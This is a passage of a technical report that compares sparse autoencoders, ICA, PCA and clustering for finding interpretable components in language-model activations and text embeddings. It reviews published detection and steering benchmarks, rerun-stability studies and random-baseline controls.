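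Many descriptions were still too broad. If a component responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", but every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", a description that mentions only "Tom" will look perfect. Dugan and colleagues had language models write search patterns for some of the descriptions and compared the matches with the components' activity. About half the descriptions were almost exact, while the others also matched words on which the component was inactive, to varying degrees. In the theorem's terms, the precision of these broader descriptions was lower than their recall, so high recall alone wouldn't guarantee that the name predicts as well as the component.

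## Tests on language-model activations in which simple baselines did as well or better

Much of the current doubt about SAEs comes from two large 2025 studies of language-model activations. The first tested whether SAE components help detect a known concept. The second tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that a concept appears in its output. Simpler methods did better in both studies. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability (the study of how models work internally) responded to this research by announcing that it would give SAEs a lower priority, in a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*.

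The winning methods were mostly linear probes, differences between class averages, and prompts. They all need labelled examples, or at least the name of the concept. Neither study tested ICA, NMF or clustering. PCA did worse than the SAEs when used to supply a direction for a concept.

### Detecting 113 known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to answer 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The input was the activation of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, at the last token of each text.

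For the SAE detectors, they passed this activation through ready-made SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million components. They ranked the components by how much their average activity differed between positive and negative training examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The competing detectors, which used the activation itself, were a linear probe, a regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

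With so many SAEs to choose from, one of them would probably beat the linear probe on any given test set by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method with the best AUC on validation data for each task, once with SAE detectors among the options and once without, then compared the AUCs on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE detectors slightly lowered the average test AUC.

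That isn't surprising, since a linear probe trained on a thousand examples leaves little room for improvement. SAEs seemed more likely to help with poor data, because a few meaningful inputs should be easier to learn from than thousands of meaningless coordinates. So the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, the SAEs didn't meaningfully improve results under any of these conditions.

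They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One component detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The component doesn't respond to the French phrase at all, which a reader couldn't tell from its description, "mentions of living rooms".

An earlier test by Anthropic researchers had slightly favoured SAE detectors, which used each component's highest value over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a sample of their tasks, and the share of tasks that the SAE won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last token. When they too could combine information from all the tokens, the SAE's share fell to 8.7%. These shares represent only a few tasks. The paper mentions 60 tasks, but the percentages only match whole numbers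 of wins if the total was something like 46, with 1, 9 and 4 wins.

The regression on principal components doesn't test PCA in the sense used in this report, because it used labels to decide how many components to keep and how to weight them, and no one checked whether individual components matched concepts.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of SAE components. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they used 72 training texts that express it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that don't, taken from the Gemma model's ordinary answers. The test texts also included near misses, in which a related word appears in another sense.

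The simplest winning method is the difference in means. It takes the average activation of texts with the concept and subtracts the average activation of texts without it. A new text's score is the dot product of its activation with the resulting vector. For steering, the method adds a multiple of the same vector to the model's activations. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

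The table gives averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights.

| Method | What it needs | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
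| ReFT-r1 | labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | name of the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, component chosen with labels | labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | labelled texts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, component chosen by its description | name of the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA | texts with the concept | not tested | 0.615 |

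The SAE's AUC of 0.695 largely reflects the quality of the published descriptions. Each concept in the benchmark is the description of an SAE component, and this row uses that component to detect the concept. When Wu and colleagues instead searched the SAE for the component that best separated the training texts, the AUC rose to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to the difference in means. So the SAE usually contained a component that detected the concept well, but it was a different component from the one described. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a component that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

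The word counts score close to the best methods on detection without using the language model, presumably because a model asked to write about the Golden Gate Bridge tends to name it. Detection scores on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well a method finds concepts that have no typical words, such as a condescending tone.

PCA may have scored low because Wu and colleagues used only the first principal component of the texts that express the concept. This is the direction in which those texts differ most from each other, and there's no reason to expect it to separate them from other texts. (Computing it from all the training texts made no significant difference.) An analyst would normally compute many components and look for the relevant one, as was done for the SAE row with labels.

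The methods rank differently on steering than on detection. Prompting is the best at steering by a wide margin, and the linear probe steers worse than the SAE even though it is nearly the best detector. Using labels to choose the SAE component didn't improve steering. Evidently, a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily produce that concept when used for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the steering result. They labelled SAE components using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They measured how well each component's activity predicted each tag. After dropping rare tags and components with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best component-tag pairs and chose a steering strength separately for each. Their components scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench but still below prompting.

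This shows that some SAE components steer well, but not that an SAE has such a component for most concepts, because the procedure keeps only the best matches, while AxBench tested steering towards every concept on its list. The procedure also needs tagged texts, which removes the SAE's main advantage over a probe.

### ICA against public SAEs

Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs, PCA and ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training. They used two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Their two tests come from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs.

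Sparse probing limits how many components a detector can use. To detect the topic "World" in a set of news articles, for example, the test averages each component's activity over the tokens of each article, picks the components whose averages differ most between "World" and the other topics, and trains a linear probe on only those. Liu and Han split every ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative half.

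ICA was competitive with the public SAEs on all three models and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. Since PCA and ICA span the same space, the gap between them comes mainly from limiting the probe to a few components. On one Gemma layer, Liu and Han also tested SAEs with smaller dictionaries, in case large dictionaries put SAEs at a disadvantage under this limit, but the smaller SAEs still scored below ICA.

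The second test, targeted perturbation, measures how well a method can remove one topic without disturbing the others. Liu and Han train a probe for each topic, set the components most associated with one topic to zero, and measure how all the probes respond. Ideally, only the probe for that topic gets worse. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or medium number of components were removed, but the SAEs matched or beat it when many were. One reason is that ICA has fewer components. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates per activation, so ICA can return at most 2,304 components, or 4,608 halves, while the SAE has about 16,000 components. Removing 200 takes away at least 4% of ICA's halves but only a little over 1% of the SAE's components, so damage to other topics is harder to avoid with ICA. Liu and Han caution that scores on this test can depend on its settings, and they don't rely on it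 alone.

ICA's results are more impressive given how little data it used. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, the public collection for Gemma 2, took between 4 and 16 billion tokens to train. Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer, although they had to normalise the activations and relax the stopping rule to make it converge. They present ICA as a first look at a layer that can help decide where a larger dictionary is worth training, not as a replacement for SAEs.

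### Concepts behind a classifier's decisions

A third kind of test identifies the concepts a classifier uses. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) adapted seven language models to four tasks: classifying news by topic, film reviews by sentiment, and tweets by sentiment, and detecting offensive tweets. They took one activation per text, at the position where the model gathers the information it uses to classify the text, and extracted 20 concepts with each of five methods.

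ICA and an ordinary TopK SAE used only the activations, while ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and ClassifSAE also used the classifier's predictions. ConceptSHAP finds concepts that can be used to recover those predictions, and HI-Concept also favours concepts whose removal changes them. ClassifSAE, which Le Bail and colleagues introduced, trains an SAE together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the original classifier's predictions from a few of the SAE's components. It also penalises components active on more than about a tenth of the texts.

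The table averages the published results over the seven models. "Predictions kept" is the share of texts that get the same prediction when the concepts replace the original activation. "Predictions changed" is the share of texts containing an active concept whose prediction changes when that one concept is removed. "Similarity" is how alike the texts that share a concept are, measured with a separate embedding model, where zero is the dataset average.

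| Method | Uses predictions | Predictions kept | Predictions changed | Similarity | Texts where a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | no | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| TopK SAE | no | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ConceptSHAP | yes | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | yes | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| ClassifSAE | yes | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

ClassifSAE has the highest similarity on six of the seven models (ConceptSHAP is slightly ahead on the Llama model), and HI-Concept usually has the strongest effect on predictions, as expected from what each method rewards. The comparison puts ICA, which seems to do badly on both measures, at a disadvantage. An ICA score is practically never exactly zero, so every ICA concept counts as active on every text. Removing an ICA concept changes 3.1% of predictions, averaged over the whole dataset, including texts where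 its score is close to zero. Removing a ClassifSAE concept changes 13.4% of predictions, but only among the 9% of texts where the concept is active. That is very roughly 1.2% of all texts, so by this count removing an ICA concept changes more predictions.

Le Bail and colleagues counted only the active texts so that sparse concepts wouldn't look weak, which is reasonable for explaining individual decisions. They could have made the comparison fairer to ICA by splitting each of its components in half and counting only the highest-scoring texts as active.

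The fairest comparison in the table is between ICA and the ordinary SAE, since neither used the predictions. The SAE's concepts group more similar texts, but its advantage almost disappears on the two largest models (0.058 against 0.056 and 0.065 against 0.044). ICA preserves more of the classifier's decisions on all seven models. Adding the classifier and the limit on activity to the SAE improved similarity more, from 0.19 to 0.41.

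### What the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains

Peng and colleagues reconcile the conflicting results on SAEs by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. The negative results come from detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, and the positive ones come from discovery. Their examples of discovery are hypothesis generation and work by Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. A component for "rabbit" was active after the first line ended in "grab it" and before the model began the second, which suggests that the model plans its rhymes. This is an example of discovery because nobody would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

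They also offer a reason for the poor detection results. An SAE computes its components from the activation, so the components can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. This is true, but it would also be true of a method that improved detection, because a learner with ten examples may do better with less information in a more convenient form. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help in this way and found no benefit.

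The AxBench detection results fit this distinction well. A good component usually existed, but it was hard to find from its description. Someone looking for unknown concepts doesn't have this problem, because they start with a component and its relation to an outcome, then interpret the component.

The steering results are weaker evidence that SAEs handle known concepts badly. Prompting probably wins mainly because developers train models to follow instructions, as Peng and colleagues note. They accept that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts and cite some encouraging results. Jørgensen and Hansen's results are also encouraging.

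Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs for discovery, where the SAE's advantage is less clear. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one SAE component separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, although it mostly responded to full stops. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then found that they could have learned this without an SAE, because their ordinary linear probe responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

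Similarly, in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a component for ungrammatical text repeatedly contradicted the labels, and often the labels were wrong. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their votes differed from a quarter of the labels. The linear probe exposed the same errors. The component classified the mislabelled sentences much better than the probe did, but this is partly built into the test, since a detector scores well on those sentences by contradicting the labels it learned from. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the component must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

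In both cases the SAE led to the discovery, and the researchers worked out the alternative afterwards, which was easier because they knew what to look for. The linear probe also needs an outcome to predict, and as Kantamneni and colleagues concede, it gives one coarse direction, while an SAE can give many separate reasons for the same prediction. I think this moderately supports Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are better suited to discovery than supervised probes are.

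Like SAEs, ICA and clustering don't need labels, and an analyst can select, name and test their components in the same way. Peng and colleagues tolerate unreliable SAE components because the analyst tests them at the end, but that reasoning applies equally to unreliable clusters. Their main evidence that SAEs discover more than other methods is a comparison by Movva and colleagues, which left out ICA and k-means.

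Liu and Han's results give some reason to expect ICA to do well at discovery. They drew 50 ICA components at random from each of their three models and had experts describe them, using test sentences that should and shouldn't activate the component. The experts could describe 142 of the 150 and were highly confident about 127. A second expert checked those 127 with new sentences and found full support for 121 descriptions and partial support for the other six. The descriptions included single words, video-game talk, and references back to one of two alternatives. Nobody put SAE components through the same procedure, so we can't tell which method gives more components that experts can describe.

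ICA and SAEs also find partly different components. Liu and Han compared each ICA component with the most similar direction in the public SAE for the same layer. Among the components they had sampled, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44, depending on the model, and a few ICA components had no close counterpart. The comparison can also reveal inaccurate descriptions of SAE components. One SAE component in Gemma was publicly described as "positive affirmations and encouragement", but the closest ICA component seemed to be about narratives centred on women. In Liu and Han's test, the SAE component's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasm for books and travel, 77.0 when the sentence was changed to be about a man, and 40.8 when it was about a man's enthusiasm for cars and football. An analyst who only wants to discover concepts could run both methods and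 keep the concepts that hold up in testing.

### What carries over to text embeddings

The steering results have no counterpart for text embeddings. A language model acting as a judge doesn't take an auditor's embeddings as input, so changing them can't change its verdict.

The detection results probably carry over to text embeddings, because an SAE there also computes its components from a vector the analyst already has. On Upworthy's headlines, Movva and colleagues lost predictive accuracy when they went from the embedding to the SAE's components. So an auditor who already suspects that a judge rewards apologies, for example, should train a linear probe on labelled answers or ask a language model whether each answer contains an apology. In AxBench, prompting reached an AUC of 0.929 given only the name of the concept.

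Other results depend on whether each vector represents a token or a whole text. With one vector per text, researchers don't have to choose how to combine tokens, a choice that moved the SAE's share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6% and back to 8.7%. Components should also depend less on particular words, because an embedding model represents the meaning of a whole text. Whether they stay the same when a text is translated would depend on the embedding model, and is easy to check. In the examples they plotted, Liu and Han noticed that SAE components tended to respond to single tokens, while ICA components often stayed active over a phrase or a whole topic. This difference may shrink or disappear when every text is a single vector.

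ICA's limit of one component per coordinate also matters much less for text embeddings, because the SAEs trained on them are smaller. With OpenAI's small embedding model, ICA could return up to 1,536 components, more than the 32 features that Wedgwood and colleagues took from their SAE to study judges. The largest SAE in Movva and colleagues' study had 4,096 features.

The amount of data may be the more serious limit for both SAEs and ICA. The SAEs in the negative studies were trained on billions of tokens, while an analyst of text embeddings may have 10,000 or 200,000 texts. Le Bail and colleagues trained on collections of about this size, with one vector per text, and their ordinary SAE had components that were active on 18% to 45% of the texts, depending on the model. They attribute this to the small training sets, which the SAE had to go through many times. Their setting is the closest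 of these studies to text embeddings, so anyone who trains an SAE on a small collection should check how often each component is active before naming it. A small collection may also limit ICA, because its results depend heavily on rare extreme values, and Liu and Han had a million activations.

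## Reruns and random controls

A component can have a good name and predict an outcome but still be an accident of one run. An analyst can test for this by rerunning the method and checking which components reappear. The analyst can also replace part of the method with random numbers to see how good the results look when there is less to find.

### Why two runs differ

PCA has no random start, so its components change only with the sample of texts, except that some software uses a randomised approximation for large collections, which adds a little variation. The components change most when two of them have nearly equal variances. Suppose two components have independent scores with true variances of 1 and 0.98. In a sample of 10,000 texts, the covariance between their scores will typically be about 0.01 away from zero. The sample's components are then rotated from the true ones by an angle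 θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 1, so θ is about 22 degrees. If the second variance is 0.8, θ is less than 3 degrees.

FastICA (the usual algorithm for ICA), NMF and k-means all start from a guess and adjust it until small changes no longer improve it, so different starting guesses can give different results. Analysts often run k-means from several starts and keep the run with the smallest error, which reduces the variation without removing it. LDA software either starts from a random guess or keeps drawing topics at random while it runs.

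In BERTopic the randomness comes from UMAP, the step that compresses the embeddings. HDBSCAN gives the same clusters for the same compressed points, but a small shift in those points can change whether a group of texts is dense enough to count as a cluster. Fixing UMAP's seed makes a run repeatable, but doesn't show whether another seed would give the same topics.

An SAE can learn different components when it is retrained because it starts from random weights, usually goes through the data in random order, and has a loss with many local minima. The components also depend on the size and sparsity the analyst chooses.

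### Scoring a rerun

Components come out in an arbitrary order, so component 7 of one run may correspond to component 212 of another. To match them, researchers compute the cosine between every component vector of one run and every one of the other. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. In 1,536 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.08 of zero.

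Suppose one run gives components A, B and C, another gives 1, 2 and 3, and the cosines are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs A with 1, B with 3 and C with 2, for an average of (0.95 + 0.58 + 0.55)/3 = 0.69. Matching B with its closest partner would leave C with component 3 and lower the average to 0.68. Trying every matching is impossible with thousands of components, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one efficiently.

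Many studies count a component as recovered only if its cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. By that rule only A was recovered, so the average of 0.69 does not mean that about two thirds of the components returned. Matching each component to its nearest neighbour raises the average to 0.70, but it matches both B and C to component 2.

The second run still partly recovered the plane that contains B and C, but with different axes. If components 1, 2 and 3 are at right angles to each other, components 2 and 3 together account for 0.60² + 0.58², or 70%, of B's squared length and 55% of C's.

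PCA and ICA components have arbitrary signs, so the analyst should ignore the sign of the cosine when comparing them. Clusters are easier to compare by membership, for example by counting the pairs of texts that both runs put together or both keep apart. Every method gives each text a value on each component, so an analyst could compare all the methods on one scale by correlating these values over the same held-out texts.

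### How much of an SAE comes back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on activations of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 components, and the two used the same data in the same order, differing only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose matched the components once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a component as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their components. For SAEs with 131,000 components on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

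Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the components in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these components still had good descriptions. One was active on articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The most similar component in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27, and that component's description, about punctuation and short connecting words, scored 0.46. A single run therefore misses some interpretable components.

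The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added components or raised *k*, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Since fewer components meant more overlap, an SAE with 32 components, like the one in Wedgwood and colleagues' judge study, might be much more stable. This is an extrapolation, because that SAE is a thousand times smaller than the standard SAE in these experiments.

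Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how likely each component is to reappear. Each SAE had 16,384 components, with 64 active at a time. About 52% of the components reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. On average, a component reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, perhaps partly because the SAEs were smaller and the matching rule was looser, since it compared only decoder vectors.

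SAEs with an L1 penalty were again more stable. With about 62 components active on average, 81% of their components were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable. However, they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE with 64 active components. Training the TopK SAE for longer, even on 10 billion tokens, reduced its share of unstable components only to about 8%.

The unstable components mattered less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable components as stable ones, to compensate for their lower activity, and the explained variance still fell much less. The descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable components and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. An auditor still shouldn't simply discard unstable components, because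 some of them respond to punctuation and formatting, and a judge may well reward formatting.

As in the example with B and C, the unstable components tended to lie in a region that recurred across runs. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 known directions in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a component for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane can be divided up in too many equally good ways. The experiment shows that this ambiguity can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

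### Directions, names and conclusions

Features matched by their vectors can still have different descriptions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the smaller run's feature was described as medical topics such as cancer, and the larger run's as mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both descriptions were about comparative adjectives and adverbs.

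Even with little data, reconstruction was close to that of the large run, but the components differed from the large run's. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share of components that passed Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2% with 5 million activations, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%. These shares shouldn't be judged against 100%, because even two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations would presumably not match completely.

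The figures may even overstate how well SAEs trained from separate seeds would match. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched components have the same index in both SAEs, such as 2,782. That would almost never happen by chance among many thousands of components, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from one seed. Stability tests should vary the seed as well as the data.

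An auditor cares most about whether the conclusions replicate, and can test this by repeating the whole audit, from fitting the components to the final significance test, with new seeds and new samples. A language model can then mark which concepts from each run apply to each text in the same held-out set. A finding has replicated if the concepts from two runs apply to nearly the same texts and have effects in the same direction.

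Conclusions can also change even if the components stay the same. An L1-penalised regression selects only some of the components that predict the outcome about equally well. If the judge reverses a few verdicts, the regression may select different ones, which changes the list of findings.

A component can be stable without representing a meaningful concept. A principal component may blend the same five properties in every sample, and a component may recur because half the texts came from a website that adds the same footer.

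### What a more stable SAE costs

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts the component vectors, which can point anywhere in an ordinary SAE. Each must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version lets each vector move a short distance from its average. Averaging over millions of points would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first use k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 centres and average those.

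They tested this on image models, running each method four times. The table gives results for the model DINOv2 with 2,000 components. Convex NMF is a variant of NMF whose parts are also averages of data points.

| Method | Average matched cosine | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
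| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is about as stable as the NMF variants and reconstructs almost as well as the TopK SAE. Apart from the extra k-means step, its drawback seems to be that its components resemble each other more. Coherence, which measures this resemblance, rises from 0.73 for the TopK SAE to 0.97. Fel and colleagues regard this as useful structure, but similar vectors are also easier to match between runs. Their published code also starts the component vectors at the k-means centres instead of at random positions. If the runs share the same centres, much of the variation between seeds is gone before training begins.

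Fel and colleagues take the TopK SAE's average of about 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the concepts return and half are new. As the example with A, B and C shows, an average can't establish this, because every component might have returned with a cosine of about 0.5.

Another of their tests is closer to text embeddings because it uses one vector per image. Each image was a collage of four objects from a known set of 9 to 20, and each method had as many components as the set had objects. For each object, they found the component that best detected it. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE had an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for semi-NMF, 0.81 for both ICA and the TopK SAE, 0.80 for PCA and 0.77 for k-means. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the size of the set, so the older methods and the TopK SAE did only moderately better than that.

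Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the components of several SAEs, merged near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. Training several SAEs multiplies the compute required, which matters for a large language model but much less for 200,000 text embeddings.

All these reruns used activations or images, so the figures don't rank the methods' stability on text embeddings.

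### When ICA fails to settle

FastICA stops when its components no longer change direction from one step to the next. The standard rule requires every component to settle, so a few that keep oscillating can make the whole fit fail. Liu and Han used one million activations per layer of GPT-2 Small and got an accepted fit for only 2 of the 12 layers under this rule.

They scaled every activation to length 1 so that a few very long vectors wouldn't dominate. If a fit still failed the strict rule, they accepted it if 95% of its components had settled. Scaling alone raised the number of layers with an accepted fit to 8, the looser rule alone to 6, and both together to 10. They kept the unsettled components but flagged them. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. ICA's competitive probing scores come from fits made this way, so an analyst using off-the-shelf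 software may not reproduce them.

A fit can settle without being reproducible, since a run from another starting point could settle somewhere else. With scaling and the strict rule, Liu and Han got 9 accepted layers from only 1,000 activations, compared with 8 from a million. Yet each GPT-2 Small activation has 768 coordinates, so components fitted to so few examples are unlikely to reappear in a new sample.

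The scaling may be unnecessary for text embeddings, because OpenAI's embeddings already have length 1. Recording how many components converged is still worthwhile, as is doing a second run from a different starting point.

### SAEs with random parts

A rerun can't show whether training an SAE achieved much, because an SAE with fixed random component vectors would be perfectly stable if every run used the same random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs of this kind as a control.

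One experiment used artificial data, for which the true directions were known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in practice, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right components.

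For real activations they built three partly random SAEs:

- **Frozen decoder.** The component vectors stay random and only the encoder learns, as in Benson and colleagues' control on satellite data.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The component vectors can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the component vectors.

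They compared these with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, naming, probing and editing. The probing test uses the single component that best detects a known concept. The RAVEL editing test swaps component values between two words, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The frozen decoder in the table uses random vectors drawn to match the spread of the real activations.

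| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on naming, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful components. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

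The abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these scores come from different baselines, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, and neither scores as high on the other test. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

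The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random, because training can move each vector until its cosine with its starting value falls to 0.8. At that limit, the vector can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting value (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given concept. However, a stricter limit of 0.95 lowered probing only to 0.637 and editing to 0.681, so the SAE doesn't seem to depend heavily on how far its vectors can move.

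For text analysis, the frozen encoder is the most relevant control, because the encoder determines which texts activate a component, and names and predictions depend on those activations. With a frozen decoder, the encoder is still trained, so good names are less surprising. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the components had a naming score above 0.7, and probing accuracy was 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5. Training the encoder seems to help, but good scores for a few selected components are weak evidence of this, because some components score well even when the encoder is frozen.

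The study also suggests why seeds matter so much. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. At that point, most of its component vectors had barely moved from their random starting values. If an SAE can reconstruct well while its components stay close to where they started, different seeds will produce different components.

### Untrained language models

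Another control is to replace the language model with an untrained copy that has random weights, then train the SAE as usual. The copy has learned nothing about language, so any concepts the SAE seems to find must come from the texts themselves or from the scoring method.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) added this comparison in a March 2025 update, using Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher than SAEs on the untrained one, except on targeted perturbation, one of the two tests that Liu and Han used. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results, because they designed most of the measures to compare SAEs on the same model. Targeted perturbation, for instance, depends on how much a probe's accuracy drops, and the probes on the untrained model were much less accurate to begin with.

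Gerasimov and colleagues made the same comparison with trained and untrained GPT-2 models. They found that a large share of the trained model's components were stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds, while most of the untrained model's components were unstable. Naming scores could be high for both models, so an analyst who sees plausible names but doesn't rerun the SAE could mistake the untrained model's components for real ones.

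### Controls for text embeddings

On text embeddings, the simplest control is a set of random directions. The analyst draws as many as the SAE has components, keeps the *k* largest scores for each text, and then selects, names and tests the directions in the same way as the SAE's components. Wedgwood and colleagues counted 18 of 32 SAE components as nameable. Counting how many of 32 random directions are nameable would show how much of that result to credit to the SAE.

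If you test enough random directions, some will seem to detect a concept. Suppose a concept shifts texts by three standard deviations along one direction in a 1,536-dimensional space and the texts vary equally in all directions. The ideal detector has an AUC of 0.98. The best of 3,072 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.09 with the ideal one, so the concept shifts texts by about 0.27 standard deviations along it, which gives an AUC of 0.58. That may be enough to pass a significance test on thousands of texts. Real embeddings vary mostly in fewer directions, which would raise the best random direction's AUC further.

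For text embeddings, the equivalent of an untrained language model is an untrained embedding model. Anyone can make one by resetting the weights of an open model, but this isn't possible with OpenAI's model, which is available only as a service. A simpler substitute is to give every word a random vector and average the vectors of the words in each text. This should be a demanding control, because under Freyaldenhoven's model the average preserves a text's mixture of topics even when the word vectors are random. If components from a real embedding are no easier to name than components from these averages, word counts would have worked as well. Components for tone or sarcasm should be easier to name when they come from the real embedding.

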